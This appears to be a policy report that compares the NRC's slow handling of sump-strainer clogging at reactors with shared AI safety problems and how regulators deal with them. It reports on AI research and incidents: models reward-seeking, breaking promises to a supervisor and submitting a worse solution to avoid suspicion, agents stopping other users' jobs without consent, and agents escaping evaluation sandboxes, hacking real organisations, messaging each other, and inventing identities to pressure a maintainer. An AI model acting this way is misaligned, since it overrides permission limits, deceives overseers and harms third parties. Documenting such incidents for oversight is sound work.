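The guide did not settle even its own subject for every plant. In October 1996 the NRC (1996) warned all owners that some had recently found their pumps might not have enough suction head for every accident the pumps were supposed to handle. In June 1997 the committee objected to counting on containment pressure, but by December it had accepted the staff's practice of allowing it. By about 2010, 60 pressurised-water and 19 boiling-water reactors relied on that pressure to some extent. Many of the 60 did so only in the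 sense that they assumed, as in the example, that the pressure on the water's surface equals the vapour pressure, which ignores any contribution from the air in the containment. In 2015 the NRC withdrew the guide (*Net Positive Suction Head for Emergency Core Cooling and Containment Heat Removal*, 2015).

A separate guide on debris, issued in June 1974, told designers to assume that half of the screen was blocked. This was a very mild assumption. If pumps draw 8,000 gallons a minute through a 100-square-foot screen, blocking half of it raises the water's speed to only about four inches a second, and the pressure loss through the clear half is well under an inch of water. A mat of debris over the whole screen is much worse, because all of the water has to pass through it. Most American plants were licensed on the half-blocked assumption, and many European countries followed the same guide.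 European experiments in the late 1970s had already indicated that it was inadequate, according to the conference paper *The CSNI/PWG-1 international task group on ECCS reliability*.

### The 1985 closure

Under A-43, the staff studied whether whirlpools in the sump would draw air into the pumps, whether insulation would block the screens, and whether the pumps could keep working despite whatever got through. After more than two years of experiments and analysis, they concluded in an NRC memorandum that the issue was "not as significant" as they had feared.

 

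The staff's draft package would still have applied new guidance to every operating reactor, but the final decision did not.

NRC announced the result in a 1985 letter, *Potential for Loss of Post-LOCA Recirculation Capability Due to Insulation Debris Blockage*. The staff had found that the assumption that strainers would be half blocked usually understated the problem, and that the effects depended on each plant's insulation, layout and flow, so no single solution would suit all plants. Even so, their analysis of risks and costs did not justify changing any plant that was already licensed or under construction. The analysis took into account other ways to remove decay heat, the chance that the containment would survive, and the cost of replacing insulation.

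The revised guidance therefore applied only to future plants, but American utilities had stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s. Owners did not have to reply to the letter. It identified the plants that would benefit most from a new assessment as those with screens under 100 square feet, flows above 8,000 gallons a minute and margins of less than one or two feet. But it recommended an assessment only when owners next changed their insulation. The NRC's official record of A-43 nevertheless ends with the statement that "new requirements were established".

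Declining an expensive change was reasonable if the risk was small. But the staff had just concluded that the answer differed from plant to plant, and they still made one decision for all the plants without asking any owner for a calculation. Calculations would have cost far less than new insulation.

### Barsebäck and the boiling-water reactors

On 28 July 1992, operators were restarting Barsebäck Unit 2, a boiling-water reactor in Sweden, after its annual outage. The reactor was at 1 or 2 percent power when a safety valve opened by mistake and released steam into the containment. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 92-71* (1992), the steam knocked loose 440 pounds of mineral wool insulation. About half of the insulation washed into the suppression pool, where it partly plugged the two strainers in use, and after about an hour one pump showed signs of cavitation. The plant's safety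 analysis had assumed that operators would not need to clean the strainers during the first ten hours.

The operators flushed the strainers by reversing the flow, and shut the reactor down without further trouble. They had plenty of time because the power was low and no pipe had broken. The Swedish regulator reasoned that after a large break at full power, operators would have too little time to flush the strainers, according to an event report reproduced by Laka, a Dutch nuclear archive. The regulator kept Barsebäck 2 and four similar reactors shut until their owners solved the problem. In the United States, the NRC told reactor owners it was re-evaluating its 1985 conclusion, but did not yet require them to do anything.

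Similar trouble soon occurred at American plants. At Perry in Ohio, debris plugged strainers twice in early 1993, and the pressure bent them. The second time, glass fibre from ventilation filters that had fallen into the pool caused the blockage. At Limerick in Pennsylvania, in September 1995, a thin mat of fibre and sludge collected on a strainer after a safety valve stuck open. No pipe had broken in any of these events, which showed that a strainer could clog without the debris from a large break.

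In May 1996 the NRC asked owners of boiling-water reactors to deal with the problem, and all of them installed larger strainers. The NRC finished its reviews in 2001. An NRC engineer who later argued for handling other plants the same way described these reviews as fairly light. He recalled that the staff had accepted owners' statements of compliance and relied on an overall judgement.

### Larger strainers first, tests afterwards

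The research on boiling-water reactors also undermined A-43's findings on pressurised-water reactors. A break could produce more debris than the earlier studies had found, and finer debris, which travels more easily. Fibres and particles together could block a strainer much more than the same amount of either alone. The NRC opened Generic Safety Issue 191 in 1996 to study the problem. According to NRC's *Issue 191*, the agency considered the issue "nearly-resolved" that September because it had an action plan. Two years later it ranked the issue HIGH.

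In 2001 the staff completed calculations for 69 cases representing the country's pressurised-water reactors. They concluded that clogging was a credible concern but lacked the data to tell which plants were vulnerable. In June 2003, before there was an accepted method for the full calculation, the NRC asked owners either to confirm that they complied with the emergency cooling rule or to describe what they were doing to reduce the risk in the meantime.

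In September 2004, Generic Letter 2004-02 asked every owner to evaluate each of its plants and make any necessary changes. The committee had debated whether to wait until the guidance for these evaluations was finished. In its *Proposed Draft Final Generic Letter on Potential Impact of Debris Blockage* (2004), it recommended going ahead with the letter so that owners could start collecting information, although research on chemical effects was still under way.

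Owners of all but three plants promised to install new strainers, and the other three plants had got new ones within the previous five years. An NRC schedule shows that inspectors finished checking the changes in June 2008. The inspectors had verified that owners made the promised changes, but not that the strainers were big enough. Owners had often installed the strainers, with the NRC's encouragement, before anyone tested how they would perform.

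Meanwhile, the chemical tests had made the problem look worse. From 2004 to August 2005, the NRC and the industry simulated the water in a sump after an accident and found that chemical reactions produced solids that could plug a bed of fibres. These solids could considerably increase the pressure lost across a strainer. One concern was the combination of dissolved calcium with phosphate, which some plants used to control the water's acidity. Some owners switched to a different chemical, and others removed insulation.

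NRC's *Background Discussion and Technical Issues*, a staff history, describes problems with the strainer tests themselves. The results depended heavily on which kind of debris reached the strainer first. Another set of tests was meant to show that a break would damage less insulation than the NRC assumed, but part of the pipework was narrower than the nozzle, so the jet was much too weak. The NRC rejected those results in 2010, and owners who had relied on them had to recalculate.

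In a formal dissent in 2008, Ralph Architzel, an engineer on the NRC's review team, argued that the agency was now asking for too much, since the larger strainers had dealt with the most significant risks. He wanted the NRC to close the issue and later check compliance only at the plants where the risk justified it. The NRC's senior manager rejected the appeal in *Decision on Differing Professional Opinion Appeal Concerning Closure Process* (Borchardt, 2009). He agreed that the new strainers had made plants much safer and was "not pleased with the timeliness" of the work, but he thought verifying compliance was important. Architzel was probably right that the first changes brought most of the benefit. But the chemical tests had just shown how unreliable earlier estimates could be, and his proposal would have closed the issue again before anyone knew whether the solution was adequate.

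### Fibre in the core and the 2019 closure

By April 2010 the staff had settled the performance of the strainers at more than half of the pressurised-water reactors and hoped to close the issue that year, according to slides by the NRC (2010). The main obstacle was debris that passed through the strainers and collected in the core, where it could block water from reaching the fuel. The industry had tried to settle this by calculation, but comments from the committee in 2008 led the staff to ask for tests, which produced a very strict limit of 15 grams of fibre for each fuel assembly. Larger strainers may add to this problem. The Swedish regulator's *Fibre Clogging in Nuclear Power Plants* (SSM, 2020) mentions fibre as a side effect of the bigger strainers that Swedish plants installed after Barsebäck.

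In December 2012 the NRC's commissioners gave owners three options: show that their plants met the 15-gram limit, take extra precautions while they did more tests or a risk analysis, or use the approved methods for the strainers and a risk analysis for the core. The owners of nineteen reactors chose the first option, and the NRC closed those cases between December 2013 and May 2016.

The NRC closed the generic issue on 23 July 2019, before it had finished verifying each plant. Its *Generic Issue Management Control System Report* gives two reasons: every owner had greatly enlarged the strainers, and the staff now judged the risk from debris in the core to be low. The NRC's record of the issue lists 25 reactors where the question of debris in the core was still formally open, five of them at plants due to shut down.

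### The charge of delay

The three dates are far apart for most of these decisions:

| | Decision reached | Plants changed | Change verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Guide 1 | November 1970 | Optional | The NRC asked all owners for their calculations in October 1997 |
| A-43 | October 1985 | No change required | Nothing to verify |
| Strainers in boiling-water reactors | May 1996 | Between 1996 and 2001 | 2001 |
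| Strainers in pressurised-water reactors | September 2004 | Mostly by 2008 | Installation in 2008; performance at about two-thirds of reactors by 2012 |
| Debris in the core | December 2012 | Varied by plant | 19 reactors by May 2016; 25 still open around the 2019 closure |

Lochbaum (2014), in *No Undue Risk*, suggested that GSI might as well stand for "Geriatric Safety Issues". He pointed out that in 1996 the NRC accepted a high-priority problem affecting nearly two-thirds of operating reactors, and that it remained unresolved at many of them 18 years later. He was right about the dates, but by then all of those reactors had larger strainers. The earlier delay is harder to defend, because the staff knew in 1985 that the half-blocked assumption was wrong, yet most owners of pressurised-water reactors did not replace their strainers until about twenty years later.

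The NRC had several reasons for letting plants run. The largest pipe breaks were extremely unlikely. After 2003, owners had interim measures, including steps for operators to take if a strainer began to clog, and a few years later they had the new strainers. The industry added that replacing insulation in a hurry would expose workers to a lot of radiation for little gain in safety. In response, the commissioners asked the staff in 2010 for other options, although the staff were still fairly concerned about plants with a lot of fibrous insulation.

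These reasons are fairly convincing for the years after 2008, when the remaining work was mostly to confirm that the new strainers were good enough, but weaker for the years before 2003. The NRC opened Issue 191 in 1996 because it doubted the existing screens, yet it took nearly seven years to ask owners what they were doing to reduce the risk in the meantime.

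## Safety problems that many AI models share

A badly cured relay coating or an optimistic debris calculation could affect many reactors because their owners bought similar equipment and used the same methods. AI developers also use similar designs, data and tests, so models from different companies can have the same weaknesses. Many models acting at once can cause harm that no test of a single model would reveal.

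### How developers build and test models

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developer first trains it on a huge collection of text, then on examples of good answers written by people or other models. In training by reward, also called reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times and a grader scores each attempt. The grader may be another model or a simple program, such as one that checks whether code works. This training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Throughout training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, which researchers can compare.

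An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a booking system, to carry out a task over many steps. In a pre-release evaluation, the developer, and sometimes a public body or an outside group, tests a new model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests three reasons why different developers' models might share flaws: developers train on much the same public internet, use similar human feedback, and nearly all build on one basic design, the transformer. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rise and fall exactly together. This measure probably exaggerates the similarity, because two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to every yes-or-no question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any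 particular misconception.

Flaws can also pass from one model to another when developers train on model-written answers. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied odd traits in an early-stage version of Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail people in a contrived test. They traced these two traits largely to the "teacher" model that wrote the training answers. For some small sets of prompts, using a different teacher's answers removed the traits, but removing the prompts did not. A developer may therefore introduce a flaw by training on answers that look harmless, and two developers who use the same teacher could introduce the same flaw.

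Researchers also share testing software, such as Inspect, a free framework from the UK AI Security Institute. An error in a popular tool like this could distort the results for many models.

Shared problems come in three kinds, which call for different tests:

- **Common flaws** are weaknesses that models from several developers have. A review of each model can find such a flaw, but every developer has to look for it.
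- **Faulty assessment methods** give misleading results about every model that reviewers test with them. Repeating the same test on more models will not reveal the fault.
- **Collective harms** arise when many models act at once. Each model may pass its own review because the harm depends on what the others do.

### Models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. The comparison used only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since good models will agree on most right answers anyway. Pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on the smaller leaderboard, where random choices would match 33 percent of the time, and 42 percent of the time on the larger one, where random choices would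 match 13 percent of the time. Models that shared a developer or a base design were more likely to agree, but accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes when they shared neither.

Random choice is a generous baseline, because some wrong answers would tempt almost anyone. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a more careful measure of similarity:

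similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the simplest version of the measure, two models "agree" when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree on 82 percent of questions by chance. If they agree on 91 percent, they are halfway between chance and full agreement, so their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The researchers' version also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for how confident each model is. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

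This trend may not hold for every task. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that stronger models failed in more distinct ways when writing software. Its score is zero when two models fail together no more often than chance predicts. Every pair failed together more often than that, with scores ranging from 0.80 for the least similar pair to 2.40 for the most similar pair, both weak models.

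Most of the models in the two 2025 studies are now far behind the best. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 more recent models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. Calculations from the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1 to 2.3 percent, so studying models two at a time can understate how often all the models in a group fail together. However, 17 problems is a small number, and a wrong answer key would produce the same pattern. Chen had previously corrected one grading program that misread long answers.

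### Why a second or third model may add little protection

Suppose developers use three models to look for a hazard, such as a dangerous software flaw, and each model misses it 5 percent of the time. If the misses are independent, all three will miss it 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 of the time, or 0.0125 percent. But suppose a tenth of each model's misses have a common cause that makes all three miss, such as a gap in their training data. Then all three will miss the hazard at least 0.5 percent of the time, which is at least 40 times as often.

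| Models looking for the hazard | All miss it, if misses are independent | All miss it, if a tenth have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.70% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 0.51% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 0.50% |

In 10,000 cases, all three models would miss the same hazard about once if they failed independently and about fifty-one times if they did not. A fourth model would hardly help, just as a third identical breaker would hardly have helped a reactor's shutdown system.

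The "tenth" is only an assumption, but the overlap between two models can be measured. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If one model accepts 10 percent of false claims and the other accepts 5 percent, both will accept a false claim 0.5 percent of the time when ρ is zero. This rises to 2.2 percent when ρ is 0.26 and 2.9 percent when ρ is 0.36. It cannot exceed 5 percent, the error rate of the better model.

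Among 15 open models from five families, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9 percent compared with 9.8 percent for pairs from the same family. With another method of reading the models' internal activity, it was slightly higher, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4 percent. Differences in accuracy between models largely hid the benefit of mixing families, so a developer choosing a second model as a check should consider its error rate as well as who made it.

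Shared errors are harder to measure when nobody knows the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues propose giving two models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, because one of the claims is false. This gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because it misses cases where both models consistently get the comparison backwards.

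Larger panels have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

Adding more similar models would never raise the total above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent. People disagreed about many of the items, so some of the "errors" are debatable, but Kohli found that the items' difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

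*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that choosing models whose answers differed in meaning did not by itself reduce shared failures. A separate measure of how similarly the models appeared to generate their answers did predict shared failures.

### Reward-seeking

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) defines reward-seeking as reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on it. Reward-seeking is harder to detect than wrong answers because it can produce good behaviour. It differs from reward-hacking, which means earning a high reward by doing something the designers did not intend. A game-playing program that spins a boat in circles to collect points is reward-hacking but not reward-seeking, because it has no concept of a grader. A model that decides not to fake its test results because a grader would probably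 notice is reward-seeking without reward-hacking. It behaves well, but it might fake the results if it concluded that nobody was checking.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two motives apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research, worked in three steps:

1. They generated thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos. These described a world in which the automatic grader prefers one thing and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
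2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how far their behaviour followed the grader's supposed preference.

Most of the preferences were about trivial coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, so the model had little other reason to choose between them. The researchers first checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, though it did less well with a model trained to please users.

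They then applied it to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. Later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly, on average across 14 coding tests. The change was much smaller when the conflict was between two other parties.

The most worrying result concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The copies broke the promise this often:

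| o3 checkpoint | After documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | After documents in which the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

When the grader seemed to reward honesty, the late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one. An evaluator who saw only that condition would have concluded that training had made the model more honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. But the increase in reward-seeking was small or uncertain on some of the coding tests, and all four checkpoints came from a single training run.

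Other evidence suggests the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5 percent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In another case, a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers to a task and submitted a worse solution so that its score would not look suspicious.

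Reward-based training could produce this in many models because it also favours traits that merely accompany success. Suppose half of a model's answers sound confident, and those answers tend to be better. If training makes each confident answer 20 percent more likely and each other answer 20 percent less likely, the confident share rises from 50 to 60 percent, although nobody rewarded confidence itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this effect with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In a simple simulation, a trait that did not affect the reward became more common when it was positively correlated with reward and less common when the correlation was negative. If none of the answers had the trait, training could not increase it.

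Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. The toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader rewards helps on nearly every kind of task, unlike tricks that work on only one. If this is right, developers who broaden their training in similar ways will tend to have the same problem.

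Reward-seeking may not affect all models equally. On one style preference, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted 33 percentage points towards the grader's preference, while the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 shifted 2 points. After training that encouraged reward-hacking, the shifts grew to 86 and 15 points. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the o3 result with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training by reward, and found no such effect. One small replication cannot rule out the problem, and Olmo may have had much less of this training than o3. So far, the evidence that reward-seeking can arise in several developers' models is stronger than the evidence that it usually does.

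### When the test is at fault

Shared errors also affect assessment, because developers often use one model to grade another. If both models would give the same wrong answer, the judge marks it correct. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves.

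Replacing the judge with another company's model therefore may not remove the bias. Checking some of the judge's verdicts against known answers would at least show how large the bias is. Test recognition, a model's ability to tell that it is being evaluated, can also affect results. OpenAI says it has already influenced alignment tests on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and on o3.

### Harm from many agents

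Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied what happens when each person has their own agent and all the agents need the same limited resource. They used up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in 77 simulated scenarios. For each scenario they compared a team of agents that could message each other with a "coordinator", a single agent that served everyone. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5:

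| Setting | What counted as success | Team (Opus 5, Sonnet 5) | Coordinator (Opus 5, Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 30%, 12% | 64%, 32% |
| Programmers sharing test machines before a deadline | Value of merged work, as a share of the best possible | 81%, 78% | 92%, 93% |
| Patients sharing a full clinic calendar, with facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70%, 45% | 85%, 60% |

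In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. The coordinator, which ran on the same model as the team, met one user's particular request about twice as often as the team did, so the model could do better than the team did. A reviewer who tested only one agent at a time would have missed the problem.

The causes differed between settings. When researchers shared a computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. Among the personal assistants, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the user's request, but had received it in time in only 47 to 67 percent of cases. At the clinic, much of the gap disappeared for some models when each patient gave all the facts in one call. The success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol team, for example, rose from 57 to 93 percent.

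Different fixes worked in different simulations. Clear instructions about urgent bookings raised the Opus 5 clinic team from 71 to 95 percent, above its coordinator's 84 percent. Appointing a team leader helped with the computing budget, but letting only a leader place the group order did little for the personal assistants. They did better when software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. The researchers designed these simulations to create competition, so the results do not show how often such failures happen in practice. They do show that a modest change to the shared system can sometimes work better than a change to the model. But when unrelated people's agents interact, there may be nobody who can make that change.

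Agents can also cause trouble by responding to the same information in the same way, even when they aren't competing or misunderstanding each other. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between two services, one able to complete six jobs and the other two. If all nine chose the same service, they could finish at most six of the eight possible jobs. If each chose independently with the best fixed probability, they would finish 7.4 on average. The loss from making the same choice appeared in five models, and giving the agents in a group different random numbers reduced it. In two of the models, the agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate whether they shared a number or had different ones, but the groups' results differed markedly. Measuring how often a single agent makes each choice would therefore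 not reveal the problem.

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) found a similar effect in a traffic experiment. After a warning about what other drivers might do, agents kept avoiding the road that had been quieter, even though their journeys on the other road were long. In one mixed group, an even split would have given everyone a 60-minute journey, but people's journeys were 16.5 minutes shorter than that and the agents' were about 20 minutes longer. Avoiding a road that others may rush to makes sense for one driver but fails when most drivers do it.

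### Problems that belong to one developer

Some problems are specific to one developer's models. Engels and Nanda chose the traits they studied because the early-stage Gemini had them and the other models they compared did not. Google could look for the cause in its own training data, and other developers did not need to fix anything.

Paliskara and colleagues also found large differences between companies. In the computing scenarios, OpenAI's and Alibaba's agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and zero for Opus 5. At the clinic, Opus 5 often booked urgent patients for a later day, while Sonnet 5 tended to offer them alternatives to an appointment, such as advice or a place on a waiting list. Two models from the same developer can therefore need different corrections.

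A problem specific to one developer does not need a common register, because that developer can investigate and correct it. But unless someone tests other developers' models, a shared problem may look like one company's mistake, much as the operators' error at Davis-Besse looked like a valve problem at one plant. A problem can also be shared by only some developers. Models from two of the three companies frequently interfered with other users' jobs, which makes this more like a generic issue for one class of reactor than a problem with every plant.

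## Who deals with shared AI problems now

Several organisations now look at more than one developer's models. The European Commission can demand information from developers and fine them, while most of the others depend on the companies' cooperation. None has the job of deciding that a problem is common to many models and then following it until every developer has dealt with it. These arrangements were tested in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during evaluations.

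### The incidents of summer 2026

Developers measure a model's hacking ability with "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which an agent must break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of text. They often turn off the filters that would block this behaviour in a public product, to find out the most the model can do. The agent normally works in a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems.

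On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced a break-in by an AI agent. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. During a hacking test, the models had found a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied software to their sandbox, used it to reach the internet, and gone to Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

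OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. In a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company acknowledged that in late May one of its teams had seen an agent reach the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know that agents were using a software service to pass messages to each other.

OpenAI's first disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 23 July it stopped all its hacking tests and began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found six runs in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. It published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude was told in the prompts that it had no internet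 access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had left the connection open. In four of the runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and Claude attacked that company.

Other cases soon came out. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had also attacked a real website from Irregular's test environment, after the same kind of confusion over a name. Meta said its models had hacked real systems during testing too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described its own incident in *Incident Report* (2026). One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer refused.

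### One problem or two?

Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing its report but called the two companies' incidents "otherwise quite different". OpenAI's models had exploited a new flaw to get out, while Claude had used a connection people had left open by mistake. Anthropic therefore considered its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure in how the model behaved. But OpenAI described the Irregular and AISI incidents and the Hugging Face break-in as part of "the same broader challenge" of making security keep up with the models' abilities. It promised to bring together other developers, national institutes and independent testers to improve their practices.

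Anthropic was right that the escape routes differed and needed different repairs. But Irregular's open connection was clearly a shared problem, because one supplier's mistake affected at least two developers. The faulty relays at Kahl and Monticello were a similar case.

Another similarity is that many of the agents were stuck. In OpenAI's test, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, Claude turned to real systems after it failed to reach its simulated target. AISI found that faulty instructions had led some agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Being stuck can't be the whole explanation, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

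All three organisations also ran these tests with weaker controls than developers apply to public products, and none watched the agents closely enough as they worked. OpenAI calculated that the monitoring system it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. The three accounts are good evidence that hacking tests had become unsafe to run in the usual way.

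The warning spread much faster than the Davis-Besse warning did in 1977. Anthropic found its incidents three days after OpenAI's disclosure and then urged other developers to do similar reviews. But Anthropic's review was voluntary, and nobody could require the other developers to do one.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is the nearest thing to a common investigator. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, reviewed the Hugging Face incident and published their own report. Anthropic and AISI have each said they intend to have METR review their incidents too. Because these arrangements are separate, METR would probably need everyone's permission to use what it learned in a single comparison.

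### What each arrangement can do

| Arrangement | Who can raise a problem | Who decides it is common | Must anyone act? | Does anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The regulator, its expert panel, or a developer reporting an incident | No set procedure | Yes, each developer the law covers | The regulator can test the model |
| British and US government institutes | Their own testers | They can publish comparisons | No | They can test again if the developer cooperates |
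| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Members, informally | No | No public check |
| Tests between developers | The companies taking part | The same companies | No | Only if they repeat the tests |
| International AI Safety Report | Its authors | Its authors, from published research | No | No |
| OECD incident monitor | In effect, whoever reports an incident publicly | Nobody | No | No |

### The European Union

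The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and include language models. Developers of the most advanced ones must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, and protect their models against cyberattack, according to the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control among these risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they meet these duties.

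The European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can demand information and, if the answers are not good enough, evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. A lawyer told The Next Web that a developer can be fined just for misleading the office or blocking an evaluation.

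The AI Office also has a counterpart to the reactor committee, a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts who serve renewable two-year terms. The panel can formally alert the AI Office to a large-scale risk from a model, and the office can then evaluate the model without first finding the developer's answers inadequate. In that respect, a panel alert can have more direct legal effect than the reactor committee's letters. The European Commission says the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, so at least one official body discussed them as a single subject.

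The Commission mixed the two approaches. By the end of July it was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that in late August it sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. These preliminary requests could lead to formal investigations. The AI Office could also show which weaknesses are common by comparing the answers and publishing its findings.

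By October it had narrowed its attention to the two companies. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the AI Office's requests covered security, external evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models ran in environments they could not escape.

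Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected organisations in the EU. Formal investigations of both companies could begin in December or January and could lead to fines of up to 3 percent of annual sales. On 6 December the Commission was still saying publicly that it was assessing their replies.

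An investigation could fail because the AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers tests like these. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The lawyers' argument looks strongest for the model that led the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI never meant to release. If the lawyers are right, the EU's strongest powers would not cover the stage at which these models did the most damage.

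The Commission can also learn of problems through incident reports. In September it said OpenAI had reported an episode in May, before the Hugging Face break-in, in which thousands of agents allegedly took control of a German website (The Brussels Times, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, 2026). But the AI Office has a small staff for this work. Agence Europe reported earlier in 2026 that 40 of the office's 140 people worked on AI safety.

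### The government institutes

AISI can compare developers because it gives their models the same test. The exercise that went wrong in July involved seven models and 122 runs. The institute identified 19 unauthorised actions:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

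Mythos 5 clearly behaved worse than the others in this exercise, but the zero in the last row is weak evidence that the other five models are safe. If their runs had included unauthorised actions as often as GPT-5.6 Sol's did, one run in 35, the chance of seeing none in 44 runs would still have been about 28 percent.

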